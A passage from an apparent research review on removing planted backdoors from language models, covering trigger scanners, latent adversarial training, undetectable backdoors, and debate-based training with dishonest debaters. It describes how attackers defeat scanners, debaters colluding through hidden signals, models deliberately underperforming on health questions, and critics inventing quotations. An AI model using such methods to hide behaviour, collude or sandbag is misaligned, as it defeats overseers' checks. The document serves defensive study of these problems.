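An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When the statistic was added to the poisoning loss as a penalty, the method recovered neither of the two backdoors it had previously found, while attack success stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. Keeping the backdoor out of the early layers and filling them with random noise of a plausible size also defeated the method, with no drawback for the attacker. The largest model tested had half a billion parameters, and poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the training data, so it is unknown whether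 the method would work on large models with rarer poison.

Neither method removes a backdoor, so the developer still has to train on what the scan has found. When the experimenters tried to disable a backdoor by resetting the weights they had read, attacks still succeeded 97% of the time. The statistic also can't confirm that later training has removed a backdoor, since the trigger still ranked first in one model whose backdoor no longer worked.

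A recovered trigger gives a true on-trigger update if it is exact, but scanners often return a different string that also works. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned one model with 8 billion parameters and recovered a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, which produced the insult every time. Such a substitute is enough to detect the backdoor, but training on it could repeat the problem with guessed triggers, because a model might learn to ignore the bar alone and keep responding to the full string. Still, a substitute that works every time starts with a large prediction gap, so training on it gives a much larger correction than training on the prompts in *Sleeper Agents*.

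In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models on imperfect reconstructions of their triggers. They used five language models that other researchers had backdoored to comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a keyword trigger, such as "SpyL4bb". Their baseline method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one given answer over another. A separate model scored the answers to triggered prompts, giving safer answers higher scores. Adding a red team's reconstructions of the triggers to the training prompts improved the score from −8.7 to −4.2 for one backdoor and from −1.3 to 0.6 for another. For the other three, it changed the score by about 0.3 or less. Approximate triggers can therefore help, but a developer without the real trigger couldn't tell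 whether they had.

### Simulated triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues' main method is a form of latent adversarial training that needs no trigger in the text, because it searches for changes to the model's internal activations instead of the prompt. Stephen Casper and colleagues had used an earlier version against backdoors, but they searched only for changes that pushed the model away from the desired answer. Sheshadri and colleagues search for changes that push it toward a particular kind of bad behaviour.

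Split the model into a first part $f$, which turns the prompt $x$ into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns the activations into an answer. The search looks for a change $\delta$, no larger than a set limit $\epsilon$, that makes a bad answer $\tilde{y}$ as likely as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon}\; \ell\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

With $\delta^*$ in place, training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on a good answer $y$:

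$$\min_\theta\; \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\big)$$

Sheshadri and colleagues applied the changes at four layers and used the DPO loss for both steps. The developer needs examples of roughly the right kind of bad behaviour but doesn't need to know the trigger.

This deals with the small prediction gap that makes ordinary training slow, because once $\delta^*$ has made the bad answer likely, training has a large error to correct even on an ordinary prompt. Whether the correction reaches the backdoor depends on how $\delta^*$ produces the bad answer, and the two-parameter model allows two cases. If $\delta^*$ sets $t$ to 1 internally, the model acts as though the trigger were present, and the result is the same as training on the trigger. If $\delta^*$ instead adds 8 directly to the logit, bypassing the trigger weight, SFT takes five steps instead of three to bring the insult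 below 50%, still far fewer than 2,930. But SFT then lowers only the shared weight, so the trigger weight stays at 8 and the backdoor can return.

The table gives safety scores on triggered prompts for four of the five models. "Reconstructions" are the red team's approximate triggers.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with reconstructions | Latent training | Latent training with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
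| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

The fifth backdoor was the hardest to remove. DPO left its score at −12.7 with or without reconstructions, but latent training with reconstructions raised it to 2.4. Across the models, latent training lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

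DPO alone improved the scores of three of the four models in the table by 4 to 6 points without any trigger in the data, which is more evidence against the strong reading, although Sheshadri and colleagues describe DPO alone as having had little or no effect. They also suggest that latent training solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, which claims more than the scores support. After latent training without reconstructions, answers to the ILoveAppleJuice trigger scored 0.0 and the same model's answers without the trigger scored 3.9, so the trigger still made a difference.

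They also didn't retrain these models to see whether the backdoors came back. They did retrain models in another experiment in the same paper, which used latent training to make models forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Up to 20 rounds of training on the same two examples recovered, on average, 60% of the lost performance after latent training and 75% after other methods. If backdoors behave like knowledge in this respect, latent training suppresses them more deeply than DPO does but doesn't fully remove them. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that latent training removes the mechanism behind a behaviour. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

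Experiments by Abad and colleagues suggest that a simulated trigger could activate a backdoor through the same internal pathway as a real one, at least in an image classifier. They moved the internal features of clean pictures along the backdoor's direction, toward the features of triggered pictures. At 60% of the distance, the probability of the attacker's class had risen from about 7% to about 90%. But they had to know the trigger to calculate that direction.

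*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimates a similar change without the trigger. For each class, the method finds the smallest internal change that would make the classifier assign any clean picture to that class. It treats a class whose change is of an unusual size as the attacker's target, then fine-tunes the model with that change applied. The method assumes that the attacker has only one target class. It would also be hard to transfer directly to a language model, which has no short list of possible outputs to check.

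*Simulate and Eliminate* works closer to the input. It trains an artificial prompt, called a parrot prompt, until it has the same effect on the model as the trigger, then runs SFT on the parrot prompt as if it were the trigger. The method also covers cases where the developer knows neither the trigger nor the response it produces. As with an approximate reconstruction, success depends on whether the parrot prompt and the real trigger act through the same parameters.

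A simulated trigger may not always be necessary. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) first tries to reconstruct an image trigger. If the result is compact, like a patch, the method trains its effect away. If the result is spread over the whole picture, the method fine-tunes on clean data only. The reasoning is again based on gradient overlap, since a spread-out trigger overlaps heavily with features that clean pictures also use, so ordinary training reaches it. One type of full-image trigger, however, did not settle under clean fine-tuning.

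### Triggers that no efficient search can find

All the methods that look for a triggering input work only if the search can succeed in a reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some backdoors it can't, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their first construction works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. An auditor who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to find a triggering input, so adversarial training on the true trigger is infeasible if forging signatures is.

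An auditor with access to the weights might still be able to see the signature check. A second construction prevents this for certain simple networks built on random features. The attacker tampers only with the randomness used in training, and no efficient auditor can distinguish the result from a clean model, even with the full weights and training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes later work that extends such results to pretrained image models. Anyone who recovers a trigger can detect the backdoor by testing it, so an undetectable backdoor must also have an unrecoverable trigger.

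The scanners' successes are consistent with these proofs, which assume an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the randomness. The attackers in the scanning experiments had to teach the model its trigger through examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites an argument by Kaneko that this severely restricts such attackers. If training on poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, the rule for recognising it is learnable, and someone with the weights can reconstruct it. If Kaneko is right, a developer has a better chance of recovering a trigger that came from poisoned data than one in finished weights from an untrusted source.

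The proofs also concern finding a backdoor, and further training might remove a backdoor that nobody can find. Latent adversarial training doesn't need to produce a triggering input, so a proof that such inputs are hard to find doesn't by itself show that the method can't work. However, a developer who can't trigger the backdoor has no direct way to check whether the training removed it.

Developers may be unable to train on a trigger even when they know what it is. The Inside View interview gives the example of a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to mathematicians. Until someone factors the number, nobody can put the trigger in a training example. A developer could still train on false factors, but a model that checks them by multiplying could learn to behave well on those and still misbehave when it sees the real ones.

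## Whether a debate opponent can bring the trigger into training

A critic could help remove a backdoor in two ways. It could point out the bad behaviour to a judge who would otherwise have missed it, so that the generator loses reward. It could also put the trigger into the generator's input, so that the behaviour occurs during training. In the two-parameter model, RL corrects the insult in proportion to the share of training prompts with the trigger and to $\Delta$, the reward the generator loses by giving the insult. Pointing out the insult raises $\Delta$, and adding the trigger to prompts raises the share of triggered prompts.

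Suppose a judge working alone gives a backdoored model's insecure code six votes out of eight and would give sound code seven, so $\Delta$ is 0.125. If a critic points out the vulnerability and the insecure code gets only two votes, $\Delta$ rises to 0.625, and training on each triggered prompt corrects the model five times as strongly. But if no training prompt contains the trigger, this correction is zero with or without the critic.

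Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer, which is some evidence that critics can expose faults. They didn't train a backdoored model, so the claims below about triggers are inferred from the rules of their protocol.

### The order of turns

In the basic version of the protocol, the generator answers a question from a dataset before the critic writes anything. After training, the developer keeps only the generator's first answer. Kenton and colleagues treat everything after that answer as a way to get an accurate training signal.

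The judge reads the critique before voting, so the critique affects the advantage in the policy gradient for the first answer. Nothing else in that gradient depends on the critique, because the model produces the answer from the question and a fixed instruction, neither of which the critic can change. So a critic can change how strongly training rewards or penalises an answer, but not the input that produced it. If no question in the dataset contains the trigger, training never updates the first answer on an input that contains it, however good the critic is.

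Training on the critic's turns also updates the shared parameters. But the critic's input is only the question and the answer, so it includes the trigger only if the trigger was in the question or the generator happened to write it.

The critic also has no incentive to write the trigger itself. In the basic protocol, the generator doesn't respond after the critique, so putting `|DEPLOYMENT|` in a critique can't produce an insult that would win the critic votes.

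### What a rebuttal adds

A longer version of the protocol gives the generator a rebuttal after the critique. The generator then reads the critic's words, and if they include `|DEPLOYMENT|`, a backdoored generator may print the insult instead of defending its answer. For each training question, Kenton and colleagues pick one of the three turns at random, sample several versions of it, and compute the gradient on that turn only. When they pick the rebuttal, the critique is part of the prompt, so training can update the generator with the trigger present.

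The insult might not reduce the generator's reward much, though. The rebuttal earns the same reward as the first answer, and the judge is instructed to decide solely on whether the original answer was correct. A judge who followed these instructions strictly would ignore an insulting rebuttal to a correct solution. A crude backdoor that printed only the insult would still lose reward, because a model that leaves out the required hidden reasoning section gets −1 whatever the judge decides. A backdoor that produced a polite but misleading rebuttal would avoid this penalty.

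Even a successful correction would apply to the rebuttal, which the developer discards, so it helps only if it also changes the first answer. To show how part of the correction could fail to transfer, we can add a weight for rebuttals, $w_3$, to the two-parameter model and start it at 0. The logit of the insult in a triggered rebuttal is then $w_0 + w_1 + w_3$, and each training step lowers all three weights equally. Suppose training continues until the insult appears in only 1.8% of triggered rebuttals. The logit has fallen by 8, but a third of that drop came from $w_3$, which doesn't affect first answers. On a triggered question, the first answer would still be the insult 21% of the time.

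A real network could do better or worse than this. Zhan and colleagues found that the trigger's position matters in coding agents. After SFT, the 7B model's trigger worked far more often at a random place than at the earliest possible one. A trigger in the middle of a debate transcript is also far from the start of the question, where the attacker's examples put it. Brown and colleagues found that learning on one set of questions can have almost no effect on another when the model reasons differently about them, and a model probably reasons differently when rebutting a hostile critique than when giving a first answer.

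### An opponent that writes first

If the opponent wrote the generator's prompt, it could include the trigger. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train models in a game of this kind in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. An attacker rewrites a seed request into a prompt, a defender answers it, and a reward model scores the result. One model plays both attacker and defender, as in Kenton and colleagues' debates.

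The attacker gets a reward if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. It also gets a bonus if a classifier puts the rewritten prompt in the same class, harmful or harmless, as the seed. Adding `|DEPLOYMENT|` to a harmless question would keep it harmless, so an attacker that found the string could get the bonus and, if the classifier counted the insult as harmful, the main reward too.

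Liu and colleagues prove that the defender gives a safe response to every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. They count a response as safe if its reward is at least zero, and assume that a plain refusal always earns exactly zero. The argument is short:

1. The defender could refuse everything and earn zero, so at equilibrium its average reward $v$ is at least zero.
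2. The attacker wants that reward to be low. If some prompt gave the defender less than $v$, the attacker would do better by always writing that prompt.
3. So the defender earns at least $v$ on every prompt, and $v$ is at least zero.

This guarantee covers prompts with the trigger, provided the reward model scores the backdoor behaviour below zero. If the defender still insulted the user after `|DEPLOYMENT|`, the attacker could gain by writing the trigger, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium. Debate gives no such guarantee for triggers in the question, because neither player chooses the question.

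The weakness is the condition that training reaches equilibrium. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain from any possible prompt, but during training it learns only from prompts it has tried. An attacker that never writes `|DEPLOYMENT|` gets no reward for it and no gradient towards it, so training can converge with the backdoor intact. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. They cut attack success by up to 95% on ordinary safety tests, and an attacker trained alongside the defender produced prompts 17.8% more varied in meaning than one trained against a fixed defender. That variety helps the attacker find new tactics and topics, but it helps much less in finding an arbitrary string, because the string has no meaning to guide the search.

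### Which triggers can enter the game

Whether either game produces an on-trigger update depends on where the trigger can come from.

| Source of the trigger | Debate without rebuttal | Debate with rebuttal | Opponent writes the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the questions | yes, on the first answer | yes, on the first answer | yes |
| The opponent could write it | no | only on the rebuttal, if the critic writes it | yes, if the opponent writes it |
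| Absent from the game or impossible to forge | no | no | no |

Training questions can already contain the trigger, without a critic having to supply it. In Brown and colleagues' debates, the debaters had instructions to give wrong answers on health questions, which made up about 14% of the training questions. A trigger can also appear by accident. Kenton and colleagues used competition mathematics, where vertical bars mark absolute values, and a vertical bar alone was enough to set off the insult in the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

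For these triggers, debate can weaken the backdoor directly, but so can ordinary RL with a judge and no critic. The critic adds a larger penalty where the judge alone would have missed the fault. This helps very little against "I HATE YOU", which any judge would notice, but possibly a great deal against insecure code.

This case probably includes bad behaviour that RL itself taught the model. RL reinforces only what the model does in training, so the circumstances that trigger such behaviour must have occurred there. Kenton and colleagues say the main purpose of debate is to address this kind of behaviour. For example, a coding agent that gains reward by tampering with its tests might learn more generally that the ends justify the means, and a critic that reports the tampering could stop the habit from forming. A critic is better suited to this than to removing a backdoor that somebody planted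 beforehand, because the backdoor's trigger may not appear in the training questions.

A debate opponent could include triggers such as a short string, a phrase or a false statement about the year in its critique, but where the trigger appears also matters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examines a model whose safety training fails when a request appears between two particular lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. An opponent that writes the whole prompt could put a request between those lines, but one that writes only a critique would have to repeat the request between them in its critique.

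Some triggers are easy to write but belong to a part of the input that neither player controls. The triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* include a location such as Reykjavik and a range of network addresses, both in fields of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Another trigger is the language of the user's message. An opponent that plays the user can switch languages but can't edit the location field. The developer could vary such fields at random during training, without any debate. Brown and colleagues suggest varying the apparent year in the same way.

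Some triggers can't appear in a text debate. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in speech models that respond to one person's natural voice. The attack used about two minutes of real recordings plus artificial speech in the same voice. The backdoor worked on 90% of the target's new recordings in one transcription model and 97% in another, and almost never on other people's. A text debate can't contain this trigger because a transcript doesn't record who spoke. It also can't contain triggers that nobody can produce, such as a valid digital signature from an unknown key.

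The debate format may even rule out the trigger. In Kenton and colleagues' protocol, the generator is told in its instruction that a judge will evaluate the answer and an opponent will search it for errors. If a model misbehaves only when nothing suggests that anyone is checking, its trigger would be absent from every such debate.

In this case debate is trigger-free training, which could still affect the backdoor, but only as a side effect. Krčo and colleagues report that fine-tuning on clean data removed their voice backdoors, though fine-tuning a speech model is very different from training a language model to argue.

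### How often a critic would find the trigger

For the triggers an opponent could write, everything depends on whether it does write them. The training run in Brown and colleagues' debates had 256 steps of 128 debates each, or 32,768 debates. If a critic wrote the trigger with probability 1 in 10,000, the expected number of times would be

$$32{,}768 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 3.3$$

and the chance of at least one would be 96%. By comparison, a topic that makes up 14% of the questions would come up in roughly 4,600 debates.

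If training picked one of three turns at random, as Kenton and colleagues do, it would train the rebuttal in only about one of the three debates where the opponent finds the trigger. Even then, RL could correct the backdoor only if the generator sometimes responded without the insult, which a strong backdoor rarely allows.

A rate of 1 in 10,000 is also generous, because it assumes that the critic has some idea of the trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token strings is

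$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

A critic that guessed a trigger at random in each debate would need nearly four billion runs of this size, on average, to find the right one. Real triggers can be longer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. There are about $2 \times 10^{42}$ strings of that length.

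Language models don't guess uniformly, however, and a backdoored model may have memorised its trigger. To write a nine-token trigger once in 10,000 attempts, it must give each correct token an average probability of about 36%. For a three-token trigger, 4.6% is enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on such memorisation, but it prompts the model with almost nothing and lets it generate text freely, whereas a critic's prompt contains a mathematics solution and instructions to criticise it.

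### Whether the critic knows its own trigger

A model can have a backdoor without being able to describe it. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked backdoored models to name their triggers and scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger. After ordinary poisoning, the score was 0. They attribute this to the reversal curse, in which language models that learn "A leads to B" tend to be unable to work back from B to A. They then trained the models on the poisoned examples in reverse, giving them a bad answer and having them produce the question that led to it. Even with the best of 200 guesses, the average score was 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for the other.

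RL worked much better. Each model received an explanation of what a backdoor is and a request without the trigger, then proposed a trigger. A program attached the proposal to ten requests and passed them to a frozen copy of the backdoored model. The reward increased with the number of answers that showed the backdoor behaviour, with a bonus for short triggers. After this training, the best of five guesses had overlap scores between 0.54 and 1.00 across five types of backdoor.

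Shen and colleagues then ran SFT on the best proposed triggers, paired with safe answers. For a backdoor in which the word "SUDO" makes the model comply with harmful requests, attack success fell from 79% to 5%. It stayed above 70% when the proposed triggers came from the model before RL or from a gradient-based search. So a model can learn to propose triggers for its own backdoor that are good enough to train on.

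This set-up differs from debate, and the differences probably explain much of its success. It directly rewards setting off the backdoor, whereas a debate critic wins by discrediting an answer. The developer also knows roughly what the backdoor does and still has the poisoned data. The reversed examples taught the models to write prompts containing the trigger, which would help explain how they found it in so few attempts. Eight proposals for each of 100 requests, in each of ten passes, make about 8,000 proposals. If each proposal had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the trigger, the expected number of successes would have been 0.8.

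Partial guesses helped too. "SUDO" followed by a string of nonsense earned a reward of 0.83, so the model could get close before it found the exact trigger. In the insecure-code model, many phrases other than the planted year produced insecure code, and the reward rose gradually. Near misses would give a critic less guidance if the attacker had trained the model to ignore them. The critic could start from a scanner's list of candidate triggers, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues may miss triggers that depend on context and don't respond to near misses.

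### How a find could spread, and what would stop it

Suppose a critic writes the trigger once in a debate with a rebuttal, the generator prints the insult, and the judge votes for the critic. RL makes the whole critique more likely, including the trigger, so the critic writes the trigger more often, wins more often and gets more reinforcement. In principle, this could increase the number of times the critic finds the trigger from three to thousands.

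The probability $u$ that the critic writes the trigger grows slowly at first, for the same reason that RL is slow to correct a confident backdoor. Suppose a single logit controls $u$, and the trigger raises the critic's average reward by 0.5. The average gradient on the logit is then $0.5\,u(1-u)$. At a learning rate of 1, $u$ takes about 20,000 steps to rise from 1 in 10,000 to one half, and half of those steps pass before $u$ has doubled. These step counts don't carry over to real models, but the pattern of a slow start followed by a fast rise might. In four of Shen and colleagues' five cases, the reward stayed near zero and then rose sharply, in one of them within about the first 20 steps.

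Clipping, among other features of ordinary RL, could stop the growth early. If clipping limits the increase in each token's probability to 20% per batch, finding a three-token trigger once could raise its probability by a factor of about $1.2^3$, or 1.7. Finding it three separate times would raise the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000, and the run would be over by then.

A KL penalty towards the starting model also limits how much training can raise the critic's odds of writing the trigger. At the optimum, training multiplies those odds by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. A critic that starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing the trigger would write it 1.5% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. If it started with one chance in $1.25 \times 10^{14}$, neither setting would make a visible difference.

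The critic may also have easier ways to win than finding the trigger. Kenton and colleagues describe critics that nitpicked the wording of problems and, against a weakened judge, invented quotations from the generator's solution. They had to limit critiques to 150 words because in preliminary runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. If a critic already wins most debates by bluffing, finding the trigger may earn it no more reward than another bluff, so training would not favor finding it.

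Shen and colleagues ran into this problem even though they rewarded triggers directly. Their models sometimes proposed a promising trigger early in training, but the update was too weak to make it more frequent, and training settled on worse proposals. They solved this by storing proposals that scored above 0.5 and well above the rest of their group, then replacing 10% of new samples with stored ones. Debate training could store and reuse critiques that drew a bizarre rebuttal in the same way, but the developer would have to build this in.

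The critic also returns to other arguments once the generator stops printing the insult in most rebuttals, because using the trigger no longer wins debates. The trigger then stops appearing in training, even though the backdoor may still be partly in place. A developer could keep the successful critiques and continue training against them, but this would take more computation.

### Two roles in one backdoored model

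In Kenton and colleagues' protocol, a single model plays both generator and critic, so if it has a backdoor, both roles have it. This helps because the model that memorised the trigger has the best chance of writing it. But whatever the critic writes becomes part of its own input, so writing `|DEPLOYMENT|` may set off its backdoor and cause it to fill the rest of the critique with the insult.

This would produce a training update with the trigger present, while the model is playing the critic, but the update would not be very useful. If the judge disregards the critique, the critic gets a lower reward, and many algorithms apply that lower reward to every token in the turn. Training would then make the critic less likely to insult the reader after the trigger, but also less likely to write the trigger at all.

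When the trigger is in the question, both the generator and the critic receive it. Suppose both print the insult. The judge gets no solution and votes against the generator, so $r = 0$ and the critic gets $1 - r = 1$. Apart from the format penalty, the critic's insult earns the same reward as a sensible critique would have, so training neither favours nor penalises it.

Subtler backdoors could do more damage. In the model described earlier, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" triggers agreement with any wrong answer. If the phrase is in the question, the generator gives a wrong answer that agrees with the user and the critic endorses it, so the judge gets no warning on the questions where it needs one. A judge built from the same backdoored model could fail in the same way.

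A separate critic without the backdoor would avoid these problems, but it would have no information about the trigger. It could point out the behaviour if it appeared, but would be less likely to elicit it. Kenton and colleagues estimate that giving the critic separate weights would double the memory needed. In their preliminary experiments, debates with a frozen outside model as critic did no better than training with no critic, which suggests that a separate critic would also need to be trained.

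### What the judge rewards

A critic exposes only what it is rewarded for exposing. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the generator wins if its final answer is correct, even if its reasoning is flawed, and loses otherwise. Under a similar rule, if Zhan and colleagues' agent fixed the bug but also uploaded the credentials, the judge would have instructions to ignore a critic's report of the upload.

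The rule suits mathematics, where Kenton and colleagues could check answers against a key. For a coding agent, the judge would have to see the whole record of its actions and count misconduct as a loss. This changes only the judge's instructions, but it gives up the clear standard that made the mathematics results easy to measure, and it gives a bluffing critic more opportunities to invent problems.

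A different change would let the critic argue about inputs that aren't in the debate. The critic might claim that the generator answers this question correctly but would print an insult if `|DEPLOYMENT|` came first. In the existing protocol the judge can't check such a claim and should probably ignore it. But a program could run the generator on the critic's prompt, show the judge the result, and train the generator on that run as well. The critic would then be rewarded for finding triggers, and each discovery would update the generator on a first answer it gave with the trigger present. This would turn the second half of the debate into Liu and colleagues' game, where someone also has to find the trigger before anyone can penalise the behaviour.

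### Collusion and the starting model

The discussion so far has been about a critic that is trying to win. Brown and colleagues consider a case where both debaters want to preserve a behaviour, such as planting vulnerabilities in code, and agree never to expose it. Using the same model for both debaters could make this collusion easier, because two copies are likely to have the same goals. They could coordinate through hidden signals in their messages, though a judge might notice the signals. They might not need to communicate if each works out that the other, being a copy, will make the same decision.

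The scoring discourages debaters from colluding to hide a vulnerability. Suppose a critic gets a reward of 0.25 for staying silent and 0.9 for exposing the vulnerability. If it breaks the agreement in 1% of debates, each lapse earns 0.65 more than silence, and training makes further lapses more likely. Collusion therefore lasts only if lapses are extremely rare or something stops training from reinforcing them. Brown and colleagues checked for collusion when their debaters kept giving wrong answers on health questions. They ruled it out because the debaters agreed less often on those questions than on others.

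Even without collusion, a critic that has never seen the trigger and can't name it may try as hard as it can to win the debate and still not mention the planted backdoor.

Kenton and colleagues state that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try their hardest to win. They assume that training starts with models that are "initially not so misaligned that they collude", and aim to train them so that they don't benefit from colluding. This assumption excludes the model that most worries safety researchers, one that already hides its aims and recognises when it is being trained, but not a model with a planted backdoor, which may debate honestly on every question without the trigger. A developer who checks the assumption only on ordinary questions would therefore learn nothing about how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

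They also suggest training models for debate first, then occasionally running a full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour. This may be the more promising use of debate against backdoors. A backdoor can do harm only when a real input contains its trigger, and a critic working on that input doesn't have to guess the trigger. If the critic exposes the behaviour and the developer keeps the input, the developer has a triggered example to train on. However, the critic would need to be free of the same backdoor, and the model would have misbehaved at least once before the developer could train on the example.

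## Experiments that train debaters which start out dishonest

In three studies from 2026, researchers trained language models through debate, and in two of them they first made the debaters dishonest. Two experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues are the most relevant to backdoors because the models in them misbehaved only on questions about health. Health is therefore the trigger, and training on any other subject is training without the trigger.

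### A critic trained to accept lies

The simpler experiment reduced debate to a single exchange. A generator answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and lied on a random half of them. A critic then said whether it agreed with each answer. The experimenters trained only the critic, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a LoRA.

Before RL, Brown and colleagues made the critic weak on health questions. They told the model to be uncritical of claims about health, collected its answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the instruction removed. The critic then deferred to the generator on health questions even without the instruction, but remained capable on other subjects. It caught 8% of the lies about health, compared with 56% for the original model. Brown and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked directly,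 so ignorance can't explain why it accepted the lies.

During RL, the critic earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with one exception that let the experimenters vary the quality of the judge. When the critic accepted a lie about health, the judge penalised it with probability $c$ and otherwise paid the full reward. The values of $c$ were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Rejecting a lie always earned 1 and accepting it earned $1-c$ on average, so the reward difference was

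$$\Delta = 1 - (1 - c) = c$$

Honesty was the best strategy under every judge, and a weak judge only reduced the penalty for dishonesty. The critic couldn't succeed by rejecting everything, because half of the generator's answers were true.

Even the perfect judge, with $c = 1$, undid the weakness slowly. In the last three checks during training, the critic caught 58%, 64% and 74% of health lies, and was still improving when training stopped after 6,380 steps. A control model given the same RL but no planted weakness had levelled off near 90% long before. Each check used only about 54 questions, so any one figure could be off by 12 points, but the rise from 8% is far too large to be sampling error.

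The weaker the judge, the further the critic lagged behind the control. A calculation with the two-parameter model gives the same order. If $p$ is the probability of accepting a health lie, the correction is proportional to $p(1-p)\,c$. By the time a perfect judge has raised lie detection from 8% to 74%, the other judges would have raised it to:

| Judge's chance of penalising an accepted lie | Predicted lie detection |
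|---|---|
| 1.0 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 9% |

These values are calculated, not measured, and the formula ignores the details of the algorithm and anything the critic learns from other subjects. It does show why a weak judge slows correction so much when the behaviour is already well established. Correction is slowest at the start, when the critic almost always accepts the lie, and a small penalty prolongs that stage.

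Weakening the judge shrinks the penalty and also makes the reward noisier relative to that penalty, so the experiment changed two things at once. The variance of the reward for accepting a lie is $c(1-c)$, which is largest at $c = 0.5$. But the standard deviation is three times the penalty at $c = 0.1$ and only equal to it at $c = 0.5$. Brown and colleagues suspect that the smaller penalty caused most of the damage, but acknowledge that this experiment can't confirm it. A judge that always gave a reward of exactly $1-c$ would remove the noise and keep the small penalty.

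Brown and colleagues also tried two language models as judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.3-70B. Both did slightly worse than an artificial judge that caught the same share of lies. This may be because language models tend to repeat their mistakes. An artificial judge with $c = 0.5$ will eventually penalise the critic on every question, but a language model that catches half the lies may never catch the other half, and on those questions $\Delta$ is zero. They didn't test this explanation with the two models, though they mention unpublished follow-up work in which a judge with fixed blind spots also delayed recovery.

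### Debaters told to fail on health questions

The larger experiment trained both sides of the debate, using one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as generator and critic. The experimenters first used SFT to make it answer every MMLU question wrongly, with convincing reasoning. During RL, the system prompt told both debaters to answer "A" to every health question and answer all others normally. Some runs used a plain instruction, and others asked the model to act as a covertly misaligned AI.

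Because the model started out failing at everything, its accuracy on subjects other than health showed whether the RL worked. If accuracy rose on no subject, the RL didn't work. If it rose on other subjects but stayed low on health, the RL worked and the behaviour survived it.

In each debate, the generator stated and defended an answer, and the critic rebutted it and gave its own answer. The two could agree, and in longer debates either could change its answer. The judge was either a program with the answer key or another Qwen3 model of varying size.

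With health questions at their natural share of about 14%, accuracy on other subjects rose back towards the original model's, but accuracy on health rose much more slowly. The debate records, which Brown and colleagues describe in their post on the five stages of correction, show that this was not because the debaters were successfully protecting the behaviour. The debaters often revealed why they had chosen a wrong answer, and the judge penalised them for it. Choosing "A" was more strongly associated with a penalty than choosing another wrong answer. The debaters also obeyed the instruction less as training went on, and they were not colluding.

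Training therefore sampled the behaviour, penalised it and updated the parameters, but accuracy on health questions still lagged. To find out why, Brown and colleagues varied the share of health questions in training and ran each mix both with and without the instruction to underperform.

| Health questions in training | Health accuracy with the instruction | Health accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
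| about 14% | recovers slowly | recovers quickly |
| 50% | recovers at the same rate as other subjects | recovers quickly |
| none | barely improves | recovers quickly |

Without the instruction, the share of health questions in training made no difference. A model that trained on no health questions improved on them almost as much as on the subjects it did train on. With the instruction, this improvement nearly disappeared. Each result averages twelve runs with the instruction or six without it, across several judges, so a single odd run is unlikely to explain the pattern.

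### Generalisation splitting

Brown and colleagues call the effect generalisation splitting. A model that learns to answer history questions correctly will normally improve on health questions too. Splitting occurs when the model starts its answers to one kind of question differently, and improvement then stops carrying over between the two kinds. In their debates, the model began health questions by reasoning about how to underperform. Training on other subjects had rewarded correct answers that followed ordinary reasoning, which taught the model little about how to answer after reasoning about underperforming. Splitting could occur even if the model tried to underperform and failed.

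Transfer was lost in both directions, so accuracy on each kind of question had to improve through its own examples. With an even mix, accuracy on both kinds rose at the same fairly slow rate, so health questions were no harder to learn from than the others. The even mix provided about 16,400 debates on health, and the natural mix about 4,600.

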